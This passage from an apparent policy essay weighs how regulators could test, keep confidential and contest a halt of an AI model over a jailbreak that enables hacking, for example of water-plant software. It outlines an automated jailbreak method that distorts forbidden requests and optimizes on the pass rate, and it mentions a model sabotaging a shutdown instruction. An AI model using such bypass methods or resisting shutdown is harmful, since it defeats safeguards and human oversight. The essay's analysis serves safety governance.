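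| It works on almost any hacking request, but in no other field | Breadth: high | Universality: middle |
| It keeps working through long tasks | No separate axis | Depth: top |
| A novice can paste it in front of a request | Ease of weaponization: high | No separate axis |
| Only the tester and the regulator have it, but she found it in three days | Discoverability: zero | Diffusion: low, or higher if others could repeat her search |

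The passage would probably rate high or critical on Anthropic's scale, partly because a reviewer could raise the level to reflect the danger to water supplies. CNAS's ratings would also support a strong response. The proposals differ more on the last row. Anthropic gives a confidential technique a zero even if someone else could find it in a few days. CNAS asks how many people can "obtain or reproduce" a jailbreak, which seems the better question now that automated searches are quick.

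The two scales also give different results if the developer shows that a free tool already writes the same attack code. Anthropic's score for capability gain then drops to zero, which ends the scoring and makes the passage CJS-0. CNAS's rating for unlocks drops too, but its ratings for universality and depth don't change. Officials would still see that someone had got past the safeguards for a whole field and kept the model working for hours. That might not justify a halt, but officials would have reason to ask what else the passage unlocks.

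### Who writes the scale and who applies it

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that rates jailbreaks of its own models as minor, and some of the scale's rules serve that interest. The rule on capability gain echoes the company's defence of Fable 5, and the zero for confidentiality lets a developer lower a jailbreak's rating by paying the finder to sign a nondisclosure agreement. But the rule that reviewers can only raise a level works against the developer, and Anthropic published the draft for criticism instead of just applying it.

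Developers' role in writing the scale is not a good reason to reject it, because they see more jailbreaks than anyone else and a regulator would struggle to write a useful scale without them. Letting a developer also do the scoring is a greater danger, since most of the judgement lies in choosing the comparison models and deciding whether an output is expert work. The government has interests too, especially after it has halted a model. A tester independent of both could score the jailbreak before learning either side's view, and publish a rating for each axis with the total.

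Even then, testers may disagree. Moussouris and Sacks described the same Amazon finding, but the capability gain would be close to zero by her account and near the top of the scale by his. The scale can't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about capability gain, which more testing could measure. Two independent scores that are far apart would be a good reason to run the missing comparison before extending a halt.

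### How hard the tester tried

A tester who finds nothing may have a safe model, or may have stopped too soon. CNAS reports that by January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The next month the UK's AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The method distorts forbidden requests until some get through, then uses the share that gets through as a score to improve the attack while removing the distortions. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 records that the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks within days.

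The institute's jailbreak may have been narrower than a universal one, so it is compatible with Anthropic's claim that testing before the launch had produced no universal jailbreak. But a few hours with a good method can evidently reveal more than months with a poor one, so readers can learn little from the number of hours without a description of what the testers did.

Effort affects the comparison with weaker models too. If a tester spends three days on the halted model and 20 minutes on each rival, the halted model will look uniquely dangerous. A developer can get the opposite result by having its best engineers help a weaker model through the task. Both sides should use the same number of attempts, tools and amount of human help for every model, and record them.

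In cryptography, CIRG asks AI companies for a similar record of what they tried, which systems they could not break, and how much effort they spent on each. A regulator could publish most of this record without endangering anyone. For the tester's passage, the regulator might report that the new tester made 500 attempts on each of five models over two days, with the same instructions and no expert help. It might also report how often each model produced working code.

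## How hazardous AI findings differ from secret intelligence

Officials were protecting intelligence in some of the main cases and content that could itself do harm in others. The table compares how long each kind of secret lasted and who got to test it.

| Case | Kept from the evidence | What secrecy protected | Who tested the evidence | How long it stayed secret | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
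| Fable 5, 2026 | The public; Anthropic got it from Amazon | A way past the safeguards, and perhaps intelligence | Anthropic, and one outside expert who read the report | Key wording: about three days. Full report: still secret | Order lifted after 18 days |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | The public; the editors could not see key affidavits | Bomb design | Cleared lawyers, and physicists on both sides | Just over six months | Government dropped the case |
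| Bird flu, 2011–12 | The public and most scientists | How to make the virus spread | A board of outside experts | About six months | Journals published both papers |
| Bank Mellat, 2009–13 | The bank | Intelligence | Judges and special advocates | Some disclosed in court; the rest still secret | Order ruled unlawful |
| LetterOne, 2022–24 | The company | Details of the security risk | A judge and special advocates | Still secret | Order upheld |
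| PMOI in the EU, 2008 | The group and the judges | French defence secrets | Nobody outside the governments | Still secret | Group removed from the list |
| Kadi, 2001–13 | Kadi, EU officials and the judges | American intelligence | Nobody in Europe | Still secret | Listing annulled |
| TikTok, 2024–25 | The company | Intelligence | Nobody; the judges ruled without it | Still secret | Law upheld |

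The intelligence has mostly stayed secret, while the core of the dangerous content was public within about six months. Eight cases don't prove a rule, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a hobbyist could work out the bomb's design from public sources, whereas nobody outside an agency could have reconstructed what an informant told it.

### Keeping out the public instead of the developer

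A closed hearing excludes the affected person mainly because they might harm the source. A suspect who learns which meeting an informant described may be able to identify the informant. A developer learns nothing comparable from a jailbreak of its own model, and it can already use the model without safeguards. NIST notes that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

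For this kind of evidence, a court therefore doesn't need a special advocate, a gist for the developer, or a ban on contact after disclosure. The ban could even cause evidence to be lost. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Those records could show whether anyone besides the tester had used her 200-word passage, but they might already be deleted if the developer first heard of the passage two months later.

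A secret is harder to keep, though, when the developer is among those who know it. The procedures for secret intelligence admit only a few vetted lawyers and officials, while fixing the problem in an AI model may take a large team. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Some of its researchers are foreign nationals, who would have trouble getting an American security clearance.

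Officials may also distrust the developer. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, cites a senior official who said that the company's response to the flaw had damaged the government's trust. Distrust might justify halting a model, but it hardly justifies hiding the jailbreak from the developer, because even a reckless developer can't do much with it that it couldn't do already. A developer that leaks the jailbreak is a bigger problem. A regulator could restrict the passage describing it to named engineers and mark each copy to trace any leak. Much tighter restrictions would probably leave the flaw unfixed.

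Suppose an informant on the developer's staff tells officials that the company is passing customers' data to a hostile government. The engineers still need the jailbreak, but if it also works on rivals' models, handing it over could help that government attack those models. The informant's report is ordinary intelligence, and the developer must not see it. The court would again need the special advocate and the gist, but only for that part of the file. Officials could abuse this split by basing the halt on the part the developer can't read.

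A rival that finds a flaw has an incentive to exaggerate it and may want to protect the tool it used to search. The developer needs the passage, the version of the model the rival tested, and the number of attempts, but not the tool.

The NSA could likewise often hand over a passage without revealing the classified technique that produced it. But the demonstration might be secret too, for instance if the model attacked a software flaw known to the NSA but not to the software's maker. A broad jailbreak works on many targets, so officials could usually repeat the demonstration on a flaw that is already public. If the danger can be demonstrated only on the secret target, the developer is in much the same position as Bank Mellat.

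Telling the developer achieves far less when the model's weights are public, as they are for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, according to NIST. Z.ai can't recall the downloaded copies, and their users can get around the safeguards without a jailbreak, so the hazardous evidence is whatever the model can do without safeguards. Hiding that evidence from the developer is still pointless, but the makers of the threatened software and the companies that host the model need it most, and the older procedures have no obvious place for them.

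### Repeating the finding

No judge could test the 1992 hiring that counted against Kadi by repeating it. In his review for the Ministry of Justice, Ouseley wrote that judges often assess testimony by checking for contradictions, improbable details, conflicts with documents and reasons the witness might have to lie. He also suggested that claimants may avoid testifying because the closed material might contradict them on points they could have explained.

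A tester can run a reported jailbreak to see whether it works. If it does, the honesty of the person who reported it hardly matters, and a regulator can keep that person's name secret without weakening its case. This makes closed cross-examination about a source's reliability largely unnecessary, along with much of the deference that judges give agencies because they can't check the agencies' conclusions.

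However, evidence of an AI flaw is harder to preserve than secret intelligence. A court can store an intelligence file and reread it a year later, but a jailbreak has to be tested on the version of the model that failed, and the developer will want to change that version as soon as it learns of the flaw. The court would have to order the company it is judging to keep the faulty version for testing.

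People may also treat a finding as confirmed because someone could repeat it. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signers of the open letter against the June order wrote that others could reproduce the Fable findings with rival models, though only Moussouris among them had read Amazon's report. Their claim was an expert guess when they made it, although Anthropic's later tests supported it.

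Some findings are too dangerous to replicate in full. If a model gives instructions for making a virus more contagious, a tester can confirm that it gives them, but testing whether they work could require making the virus. A court would then have to rely on opinions that nobody could safely check, as the bird flu board did.

### When the danger ends

An informant may need protection for life. Ouseley opposed publishing closed judgments, even after disclosure had become harmless, if there was any risk that the parties would try to reopen their cases. He thought publication would benefit the parties and the public only marginally. Someone who gave evidence to his review had proposed that a judge reconsider each closed judgment about every ten years.

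Ten years is far too long to keep a judgment closed over a jailbreak that a developer can block within weeks. Once the fix works, the court has little reason for secrecy and could publish nearly all of its reasoning within months. The risk of reopened cases, which worried Ouseley, seems more like a benefit here. If outsiders read the reasons and show that the regulator halted a safe model, the developer should be able to reopen its case.

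Someone still has to decide when the danger has passed, which is harder for a jailbreak than for most intelligence. One agency usually owns an intelligence secret and can say when it no longer matters. The tester's passage might work on models from several companies, some of them abroad, and the court would have to wait for the slowest company to add filters against it. Even then, a reworded passage might get past the new filters.

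Some flaws may have no good fix, as Moussouris, writing for Luta Security, argued about the behaviour in Amazon's report. If a more serious jailbreak also had no good fix, a rule that kept the evidence secret until the developer patched the model would keep it secret indefinitely.

Patching a model's safeguards doesn't remove a dangerous capability. Keeping the capability secret stops being useful once other models catch up or the makers of the targeted software fix it. In June, Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. A regulator would therefore have to keep checking what rival models can do long after the court case ended.

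### The need for technical experts

A good lawyer can find the gap in an informant's story, but she can't tell from reading a prompt whether it gets past a model's safeguards, or whether the code the model then writes would open a valve at a water plant. Britain's special advocates, the security-cleared lawyers who challenge secret evidence, have hardly ever called experts. Ouseley's review of closed material procedures, which the Ministry of Justice answered in 2024, made no recommendations about technical experts.

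If both sides accept a test by independent experts, lawyers no longer need to spend days in closed session arguing about how much the jailbreak unlocks. They would still need to argue about whether a statute permits a halt and whether an official had another motive, because the experts can't answer those questions. Judge Lin, for example, didn't need technical knowledge of AI to doubt the Pentagon's stated reasons.

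Finding the experts would be difficult, since Britain has had trouble retaining lawyers for secret cases. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that 25 special advocates, most of those then practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General in April 2024 that they could not accept new appointments. They blamed the government's failure to support the system properly. Qualified AI testers are probably scarcer than barristers, and many work for developers or governments.

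The taint check, which the British government insists on for every special advocate, would worsen the shortage of experts if it also applied to them. The best person to judge a jailbreak has probably tested several companies' models and knows about flaws they haven't fixed. A strict check would exclude her because of that experience, while a lax one would let her meet with one company's engineers despite knowing about a competitor's unfixed flaws.

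The US government may have no second team that could properly check the NSA's findings. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models, though this seems to underrate CAISI, which also tests them.

### If governments classify the findings anyway

These differences matter only if officials treat a jailbreak as a technical fault. They may prefer to treat it as intelligence, and American officials seem to do so already. Their hacking tests are classified, and in August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for records of the testing framework and received 132 pages, but officials had blacked out almost everything except the names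 of two people involved (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He names no source for this and doesn't identify the models, so the evidence is weak. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

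Under such a regime, all four differences could disappear. The NSA would run the tests, so it could classify the results and withhold them from the developer. Outsiders could not repeat a test on an unreleased model. A patch would not end the secrecy, because the agency would also be protecting its methods. The only experts with access would work for the government or need its permission. The NSA might also want to keep some findings for its own use, since part of its job is breaking codes and a model that helps break encryption would be valuable to it.

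As a prediction about American officials, this is probably right for flaws that the government finds before a model is released. It is less convincing for models already on sale, because any customer might find the same flaw, and the government usually can't classify what a private tester discovers on her own.

The recent encryption scare gives the prediction mixed support. By VandeHei's account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and everyone kept the matter secret for months. The developers didn't need a gist of the evidence, because they had produced it. But as far as outsiders know, nobody challenged the request.

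Closed hearings are designed for a party that wants to contest a decision. If a developer quietly agrees to hold back a model, its would-be customers never learn that there was a decision, and no judge or special advocate reviews it. Giving the developer better access to the evidence would not help, because the customers are the ones who lack information.

If a developer does want to contest a halt based on classified evidence, it is better placed than Kadi was, because it still has the model. Officials who can't reveal how the NSA found a flaw can often say what kind of request produced it, and the developer's engineers may then find the flaw themselves. If officials refuse to say even that much, the developer has the same problem Kadi had, because its engineers could still search the model but wouldn't know what they were looking for.

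## A procedure for halting a model on hazardous evidence

Neither US export law nor the EU's AI Act has rules for a jailbreak that a regulator can't safely publish. In 2026, politicians, researchers and companies proposed several new powers to halt AI models, but they wrote much more about who may order a halt than about how to test the evidence.

### Proposals so far

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Dario Amodei argued in an essay that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside testers find unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance, though the proposal would spare the small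 companies that such rules usually hurt most. It would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research.

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay as a set of options, describes when an agency could act. It could do so if a developer had not published its safety reports, or if the independent evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards, but it could not act on its own view of the risk. One option would require the agency to sue, though in an emergency it might impose a temporary restriction that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells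 Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* that in October Anthropic told California's governor the state should be able to ask a court to block dangerous models.

Under this framework, a regulator that received the tester's 200-word passage would need an evaluator to run it and agree that it was dangerous. This nearly makes independent reproduction a legal condition for a halt. The weakness is that the developer would normally hire the evaluator. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Anthropic suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases, which would help.

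The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order anything from a partial restriction to a shutdown. The order would have to be proportionate, and the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and usage records and notify users. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered. The bill sets no end date for the order and does not require the Secretary to show the developer any evidence.

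The bill would be little use against a newly discovered jailbreak. It allows an order only after an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people. The tester's discovery probably would not count, so the Secretary would have to wait until someone used the passage in a real attack, and perhaps until the attack succeeded.

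California may act sooner. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and that state officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. A proposed ballot measure would create a state commission that could issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm, according to California's Legislative Analyst’s Office. The US Senate draft that would let the government block models would also involve the federal courts (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026).

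CNAS's proposal focuses on testing. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce and rate each reported jailbreak, and meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The government's response might include strengthening the systems attackers are likely to target. CNAS doesn't propose a hearing for the developer or a role for judges, so its process could supply evidence for a halt but no way to contest one.

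Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined the legal limits on such powers by considering a system in which American developers need approval before they release a model. They concluded that Congress would have to pass a new law, that ordinary rulemaking might be too slow for AI, and that concerns about due process were "negligible". Even so, they advised lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins, which is still good advice. Their conclusion about due process looks less safe since the Hesai and Anthropic rulings of August 2026, at least for a model already on sale, because a halt takes away business the developer already has.

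### A legal test for a halt

A statute could allow a halt if members of the public can use the model to get help with a listed kind of severe harm, attackers can't get equivalent help from tools they already have, and no milder measure would be enough. The comparison with existing tools resembles the EU's focus on "high-impact capabilities", and British judges looked for milder measures in the Bank Mellat case. The regulator would have to prove all three conditions, just as EU officials have had to prove their case since *Kadi II*. Reasonable suspicion could justify the first few days of a halt, but to extend it the regulator should have to show that the danger is more likely than not to be real.

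The main benefit is that a halted developer would know what it had to disprove. In June, Anthropic argued that rival models could do the same work, but no rule established whether that mattered. The drawback is that legislators would have to list the harms in advance, and someone would have to keep the list of existing tools up to date.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, criticizes the pending proposals for leaving their triggers undefined. But lawmakers can also define triggers too narrowly, as the House bill does by excluding discoveries made in testing. A regulator would then be unable to act on a danger that nobody had listed. Lawmakers could reduce that risk if they defined harms by scale, such as many deaths or the loss of an essential service, and left the technical comparison to testers.

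### How long an untested order should last

Emergency orders commonly expire unless someone confirms them. A British Treasury order like the one against Bank Mellat lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days. *Emergency Decisions in Administrative Adjudications* (Micheli, 2024) explains that California agencies can make emergency decisions for "temporary, interim relief". States of emergency with no expiry date tend to last too long. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) found that California has no formal process for deciding whether a state of emergency should continue, and that many have stayed open longer than necessary.

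A calculation with invented figures suggests how short an order to halt a model should be. Suppose that 30% of the reports that reach a regulator describe a severe flaw. An independent re-test catches 90% of severe flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 reports, the re-test would flag 270 of the 300 severe flaws and 70 of the 700 lesser ones. The chance that a flagged flaw is severe is therefore

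$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1}=\frac{0.27}{0.34}\approx79\%$$

The re-test would clear the other 660 reports, of which 30 describe severe flaws, so a negative result lowers the chance to about 5%.

If a regulator halted a model on every report, seven in ten orders would stop a model that had no severe flaw. An 18-day halt like Fable's would then waste an average of 12.6 days per report. Suppose instead that the re-test took three days and the regulator kept only the flagged models switched off for the remaining 15. The average waste would fall to 3.15 days:

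$$0.7\times3+0.07\times15=3.15$$

The price is that in 3% of cases a severely flawed model would return after three days.

Halting at 30% can still make sense if the danger is great enough. Let the harm from halting a safe model for a day be 1, and let *H* be the net benefit of halting a severely flawed one for a day.

| Stage | Chance of a severe flaw | A halt is worthwhile if *H* is above |
|---|---|---|
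| Before the re-test | 30% | 2.3 |
| After a positive result | 79% | 0.26 |
| After a negative result | 5% | 21 |

For an attack on water supplies, *H* could easily be above 2.3, so a regulator may be right to act on the first evening. To keep the model off after a negative result, officials would have to believe that *H* was above 21. It could be that high if the feared harm is a pandemic, but then they should order a second test instead of relying on the size of the disaster to justify the halt.

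The length of an untested order should therefore depend on how long a good test takes, not on how frightening the report is. For a hacking jailbreak, 72 hours seems about right. If a biological finding takes longer to assess, the regulator could ask a judge for more time and explain what the testers still have to do.

The result also depends on how reliable the reports are. If only 5% describe a severe flaw, a positive re-test raises the chance of a severe flaw to 32%, so a regulator that receives many poor reports should screen them before it halts any model. A second positive test would raise the original 79% to about 97% if the testers' mistakes were independent. They might not be, because two testers who choose the same weak comparison model would make the same mistake.

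The best objection to a 72-hour limit is that officials could issue one order after another. The statute could forbid a new order without new evidence, and allow more time for testing only if a judge agrees or the developer has held up the test. A dangerous model might also return to service because a tester fell ill and the order expired before the test was finished. In that case a judge should be able to extend the order by a day or two, but only if the regulator asks.

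### Who reads the evidence

Courts already use confidentiality rings to protect trade secrets. For a jailbreak, the ring should include the developer's engineers, who would promise in writing to use the passage only to fix the flaw and argue the case. The developer should also be able to choose an outside expert to join. With a ring in place, Moussouris could have published her opinion of Amazon's report and left out the three words that got past Fable's safeguards.

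A ring takes time to set up and restricts what engineers may discuss with their colleagues. Some people would also object that it requires trusting a company whose safeguards have just failed, but its members could face penalties for leaking the passage.

If officials hold evidence that the developer can't see, such as an informant's report about its staff, they could appoint a security-cleared technical advocate. A lawyer and a tester should share the role, and they should be able to question the developer after reading the file, as Canadian judges can allow. The tester would catch technical mistakes that a lawyer would miss, but qualified people are scarce. The main objection is that an advocate can't replace the developer's knowledge, so a judge should not uphold a halt on this part of the file alone unless the developer has received its gist.

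The judge also needs technical help. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears disputes between companies and regulators, lets economists and accountants sit on its panels beside a legally trained chair. A similar panel, with a judge and two technical members, could be on call for AI halts. It could tell a weak test from a strong one without reading the passage, but it would be expensive for a few cases a year.

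Specialist courts may also grow too close to the agencies they see regularly. Critics have long made this complaint about the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually hears only the government's side and approves most of its requests. The developer of a halted model would take part in the hearing, which would remove much of that problem. Drawing the judge from an ordinary court and allowing an appeal to one could reduce the rest.

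### What everyone else learns

When the regulator halts a model, it should publish a gist the same day. The gist could name the version, the general kind of harm, the provisional severity, the milder measures the regulator considered and when the order expires. The bird flu board did something similar when it published its members' reasons without describing how to make a virus. Under Anthropic's framework, developers could cut dangerous details from their public safety reports only as far as necessary, and would have to note what kind of information they had removed. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to regulators.

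A gist lets customers plan and lets outsiders spot an obvious mistake. If the wording is general, attackers learn little from it that they could not infer from the shutdown. Officials are more likely to fill the gist with useless stock phrases than to reveal too much, so the judge who confirms the order could also check that it contains everything safe to publish.

The regulator could publish the test method and most of its reasons after a fix. Google's Project Zero, a precedent in security research, has long given software makers 90 days to repair a flaw. A fixed period gives slow companies a reason to hurry. If a jailbreak affects several companies' models, the slowest company could delay publication indefinitely, so a judge should reconsider the delay every few months. The passage itself can stay secret, since outsiders can assess the decision from the test results.

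Reports to the legislature should cover all halts together, stating how many reports the regulator received, how many halts it ordered and how many re-tests came back negative. The House bill would have the Secretary report to Congress on each order and the decision behind it, but these totals would be more useful. A committee could examine individual cases in closed session. The reports take little work to prepare, but legislators may ignore them and officials may leave out required information, as Hegseth did in his letters about Anthropic. A halt could lapse automatically if the regulator failed to file a complete report.

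### Paying for a wrongful halt

In the United States, a company that wins a temporary injunction must normally post security in case the judge granted it wrongly, but the federal government is exempt. Bank Mellat sued for years before it got a settlement, and LetterOne's claim for compensation failed. The House bill offers a halted developer no compensation.

Compensation would give officials a reason to test quickly, and it would help a developer that had done nothing wrong. But it could be very expensive and, worse, might make a regulator afraid to act. On the figures above, 70% of untested halts would involve no severe flaw, so a regulator that paid for every mistaken halt would pay for most of its orders, including sensible ones.

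A narrower rule seems better. The government would pay nothing for the first 72 hours if it followed the procedure, but would pay proven losses if it ignored a negative re-test, withheld the evidence from the developer without good cause, or kept the model off after the order expired. Customers such as the hospital in the invented case may deserve help sooner, because they had no part in the flaw and can't fix it. A small emergency fund could pay for their backup systems before anyone decides whether the regulator was wrong.

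### The tester's report, hour by hour

This example applies the procedure to the invented case, with one added fact. When the developer searches its logs, it finds that a stranger has been using almost the same passage since the weekend. This finding gives the regulator good reason to act before the re-test. Time is counted from the arrival of the tester's report on Monday morning.

| Time | What happens | Who learns what |
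|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The tester sends her report through a secure channel. Two officers seal it and record its hash | The officers see all five layers |
| Hour 2 | The officers try the passage on ten requests, and it works | Six people at the developer get the passage, the method and part of the attack code |
| Hour 8 | The developer reports the stranger's account and says a reliable filter will take days | The officers see the relevant logs |
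| Hour 10 | The regulator halts the model for 72 hours but exempts the hospital, whose software sends only fixed requests | A judge gets the kind of harm and the reasons for the severity rating. The public gets the gist |
| Hour 12 | The regulator warns the maker of the water-plant software | The maker's security staff get all the attack code, but not the passage |
| Hour 24 | Two independent testers start work on a preserved copy of the model | The testers get the passage, the method and the code |
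| Hour 70 | The testers confirm that the flaw is severe, and that two rival models also fail | The developer, the regulator and the judge get the results |
| Hour 76 | The judge questions a tester and the developer's engineers in private, then extends the halt for up to 14 days | The judge gets the method under seal. The public gets the confirmed rating |
| Day 5 | The regulator gives the two rivals two days to block the passage | Four security staff at each rival get the passage |
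| Day 6 | A legislative committee holds a closed session | Its members get the reasons for the rating and an outline of the method |
| Day 9 | The testers find that the developer's new filter blocks the passage and reworded versions, and the regulator lifts the halt | The public learns that the fix works |
| Day 30 | The regulator issues its final decision | The developer gets the full reasons, and the public gets them without the method |
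| Day 90 | A judge agrees that the method is now safe to describe | The public gets the method. The passage stays sealed |

If the re-test had shown that free tools wrote equally good attack code, the regulator would have lifted the order at hour 70 and explained in its final decision why the first report was wrong. If there had been no stranger in the logs, the regulator could have left the model running while the testers worked and asked the developer to watch for the passage.

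How the regulator treats the two rivals matters for fairness as well as safety. It halted one developer's model on the first evening and gave the rivals two days. It could defend this difference if nobody had yet attacked the rivals' models. If the rivals missed the deadline, it would have to halt their models too or explain why not. Otherwise, it would repeat the British Treasury's mistake with Bank Mellat.

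### Speed, leaks and weak cases

This process should be fast enough for an emergency, though officials might object that it is too slow. In the example, the regulator halts the model ten hours after receiving the report, whereas Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic the day after Amazon's chief executive spoke to White House officials. Most of the safeguards operate while the model is off. Only the developer's six hours to reply come before the halt, and the regulator could skip them if attackers were already inside a water plant.

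The objection is much stronger if it is about preparation. A regulator can't find testers, agree on terms with developers and train a panel of judges in an afternoon. Under the House bill, the Secretary would have 90 days just to write the first rules. Until a government has the people in place, it will probably rely on whatever old law works fastest, as Lutnick did. Developers would also have to report incidents faster. California requires them to report most incidents within 15 days and imminent threats within 24 hours, according to a State Assembly analysis. The governor's panel wants to shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours.

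Security officials would add that every reader is a possible leak. In the example, 11 people have the passage by the time the judge extends the halt, including the tester who found it. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be

$$1-0.99^{11}\approx10\%$$

Adding the rivals' eight staff brings the total to 19 people and raises the chance of a leak to about 17%. These figures are also invented, but they show why the judge and the legislators, who don't need the passage, should not get it. The engineers do need it, because they can make a leak less harmful by blocking the passage so that it no longer works on their model. If only officials had the passage, it would be less likely to leak, but nobody would be fixing the flaw, and the stranger in the logs already has a version of it.

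A more serious objection, from civil-liberties lawyers, is that a formal procedure can make a weak secret case look respectable. Ouseley found no case in which a British judge had refused closed hearings once the legal conditions were met. A regulator could likewise point to its judge, panel and cleared advocate while nobody outside learned how poor the evidence was.

The published test results are the best protection against this. If 30% of reports describe severe flaws, about two-thirds of re-tests should come back negative. A regulator that screens reports well would see fewer negatives. But if it reported that the testers had confirmed every halt, legislators should ask who chose the testers. Researchers could also check the regulator's old cases once the methods were public.

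That protection doesn't work for the informant's report, or for an NSA finding that the agency won't let outsiders test. For such evidence, the objection is largely right. The developer would have only a gist and an advocate, and the public would have a rating that nobody independent had checked. A legislature that doesn't want to lend its authority to weak cases could let a regulator use such evidence for the first 72 hours of a halt but not to extend it. To extend the halt, the regulator would have to find evidence in that time that it could show the developer.
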